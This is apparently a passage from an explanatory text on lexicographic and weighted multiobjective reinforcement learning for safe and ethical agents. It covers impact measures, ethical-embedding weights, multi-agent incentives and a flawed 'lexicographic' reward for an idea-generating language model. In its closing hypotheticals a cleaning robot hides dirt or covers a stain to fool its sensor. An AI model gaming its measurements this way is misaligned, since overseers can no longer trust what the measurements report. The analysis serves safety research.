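*Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to side effects. Its agents kept separate estimates for the task and for their impact on the environment. The researchers compared several ways of choosing actions based on lexicographic ordering with an ordinary single-objective learner. In each test environment, a separate score measured the behaviour they actually wanted.

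Their impact measure is potential-based, meaning that each step's impact reward is the change in some function Φ of the state. These changes cancel along a run, as with the shaping rewards described earlier, but here the potential of the final state depends on what the agent did. Without discounting, the agent therefore loses impact reward only for changes that remain at the end of the run. If it moves a chair out of the way and later puts it back, the two changes cancel.

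Vamplew and colleagues report that this measure gave the agent better incentives without anyone specifying the harms for each task. But their experiments also revealed a problem with noisy estimates, which they say nobody had reported before for this kind of agent. The obstacle example shows how it can arise. An error of 0.01 in the safety estimate changes a weighted sum by only 0.01λ, but in a strict ranking it can determine which action the agent chooses, no matter how much the task rewards differ.

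Ding, Vamplew and colleagues examine a second difficulty, which arises when outcomes are random, in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*. The designer cares about the average over whole runs, but the agent chooses one action at a time. Suppose the standard is at most 0.1 collisions per trip. Half of all trips reach a dry road with no risk, and half reach an icy one, where driving on has a 20% chance of a collision. Always driving on averages 0.1 collisions per trip, which meets the standard. But an agent that applies the standard when it reaches the ice turns back, because driving on from there has an expected 0.2 collisions. It loses task reward that the standard allowed it to earn.

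### Computing the smallest sufficient weight

A weighted sum can reproduce a strict ranking if the weight is large enough. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, show how to compute such a weight, a procedure they call ethical embedding. The training reward is

individual reward + w × (norm reward + praise reward)

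The individual reward is for the agent's own task. The norm reward is negative when the agent breaks a rule and otherwise zero, and the praise reward is positive when it does something commendable. An ethical policy achieves the highest possible return on both the norm and praise rewards at once. The aim is to find a weight w for which every optimal policy is ethical and earns as much individual reward as any ethical policy can.

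They prove that such a weight exists if the environment is finite and at least one ethical policy exists. A finite environment has finitely many policies that make a single choice in each state. Each unethical one scores lower than an ethical policy once w passes some threshold, so any weight above the highest threshold works for all of them. Fixed weights failed in the earlier task of dividing time between regions because that task required a particular mixture of behaviours. Here the agent only has to maximise ethical reward, which doesn't require a mixture.

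In Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' example, garbage blocks an agent's path. The agent loses 1 point for each step before it reaches its goal, where it earns 20. Throwing the garbage at another agent has a norm reward of −10, and pushing it into a bin has a praise reward of 10. The table gives the expected returns from the start for the three policies that are optimal at some weight.

| Policy | Individual | Norm | Praise | Total |
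|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | 4.67 − 10w |
| Avoid hitting the other agent | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 2.27 |
| Put garbage in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.59 + 2.4w |

Using the bin beats throwing the garbage once w exceeds (4.67 − 0.59)/(10 + 2.4), or about 0.33. It beats only avoiding the other agent once w exceeds (2.27 − 0.59)/2.4 = 0.7, so the weight must be above 0.7. The researchers suggest 0.71, and an agent trained in the resulting environment learned to put the garbage in the bin.

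This minimum depends on the discount factor. The published returns fit a discount factor of 0.7, with the three policies reaching the goal after three, four and five steps. With the same behaviours and a discount factor of 0.9, the minimum weight falls to 0.3. A weight of 0.5 would work at 0.9 but fail at 0.7, because the extra step needed to use the bin lowers the return more when the agent discounts heavily.

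The computation requires a complete model of the environment, including every state and action, the probability of each outcome, and all three rewards. The algorithm finds every policy that is optimal for some weight, identifies the ethical ones, and calculates how large w must be for them to outscore the others from every state. This takes much more computation than solving the task once, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues left tests in more complex environments for future work.

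Checking every state can raise the minimum weight considerably. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applied the algorithm to a simulation that penalises pushing people and rewards rescuing them. The minimum weight was 0.53 when the agent always began in the same state, but 3.56 when the calculation covered every state. A designer who used the smaller weight could not rely on the agent to behave ethically in an unfamiliar situation.

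The theorem also requires the two ethical rewards to be compatible. If the agent can rescue someone only by pushing a bystander, no policy has the highest return on both, so there is no ethical policy in the required sense. The designer would first have to decide which reward matters more.

### One weight for several agents

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023) extend the method to groups of agents in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*. They look for a weight that makes ethical behaviour each agent's best choice whatever the others do. They prove that such a weight exists if every agent has a policy that is best on the ethical rewards regardless of the others' behaviour, and that also earns the most individual reward among its ethical options.

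In the prisoner's dilemma, if the norm reward is −1 for defecting, the weight equals the fine, so the weight must exceed 2 for the first player and 4 for a second player whose payoffs are twice as large. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues consider it unfair to give some agents stronger ethical incentives than others, so they use the same weight for everyone, which here would have to exceed 4.

The method computes the weight by solving a separate problem for each agent and combining the results. It was demonstrated in a game where all agents need apples to survive, but some are better at collecting them than others. The game has a donation box, and the ethical rewards encourage agents to use it to help others. With the computed weight, the agents learned when to donate and when to take apples, and all of them survived, even though each used an ordinary learning algorithm independently.

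Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prefer this to giving each agent a lexicographic algorithm because a designer may control the rewards but not the learners, whose owners could choose another algorithm. They also recommend the smallest weight that works, since a very large one could make agents disregard their own tasks and learn poorly.

### Rewards that only look like rankings

In some recent systems, the agent chooses actions using ranked objectives. One method in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) first minimises expected norm violations, then minimises non-compliance with norms the agent has overruled, and only then maximises reward.

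Expressing a ranking as a single number is harder. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to produce scientific ideas and scores each idea on nine yes-or-no items. Five are primary, including feasibility and grounding, and four are secondary. The paper calls its reward lexicographic. If an idea satisfies at least four primary items, the reward is the number of primary items it satisfies. Otherwise, the reward is the number of items it satisfies out of all nine.

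Under this formula, an idea that satisfies all five primary items earns 5, while one that satisfies three primary and all four secondary items earns 7. The second idea gets the higher reward even though it is worse on the primary items. The formula alone does not show that the trained model exploited this.

A score of 5 points per primary item and 1 point per secondary item would rank individual ideas correctly, because four secondary items are worth less than one primary item. But training maximises the average score, so the model could still give up one primary item in half of its ideas to gain three secondary items in all of them. It would lose 2.5 points on average and gain 3.

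### Refused trades and faulty measurements

An agent with strictly ranked objectives never accepts a loss on a higher-ranked objective, however large the gain on a lower-ranked one. In the driving example, it would still choose careful driving if normal driving earned a million points and caused one collision in a billion trips. Discounting can make this worse by creating differences that the designer would ignore. If a collision is unavoidable, delaying it by one step reduces its discounted cost by 1% at γ = 0.99, and the agent would give up any amount of task reward for that delay. A tolerance or threshold prevents such extreme choices, but the designer then has to choose a number again.

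*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* gives a milder example, comparing an agent that puts one moral duty strictly above another with one trained on a weighted sum. Unlike the strict agent, the weighted one learned that it could save a person in time without going to them immediately.

Ranking can help when a sensor detects only part of a hidden harm. In the earlier cleaning example, hiding dirt lowered the reading by 0.8 and removing it lowered the reading by 1. A weighted sum favours removal only if λ is large enough, whereas a strict ranking always favours it. If the ranking has a tolerance of 0.2 or more, however, the two options count as equal, and the robot hides the dirt because that takes fewer steps.

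If the sensor misses hidden dirt completely, both options are equally good on the first objective, and the robot again hides the dirt. The ranking can even make it work harder at hiding dirt. Suppose the robot can't remove a stain but can fetch a rug to cover it, which takes 100 steps and loses 0.1 points per step. With λ = 1, covering the stain loses 10 points to avoid a penalty of 1, so the robot doesn't cover it. If the sensor's reading is ranked first, the robot fetches the rug however many steps it takes. Ethical embedding would have the same result, because it assumes that the ethical reward is correct and computes a weight large enough to enforce it.
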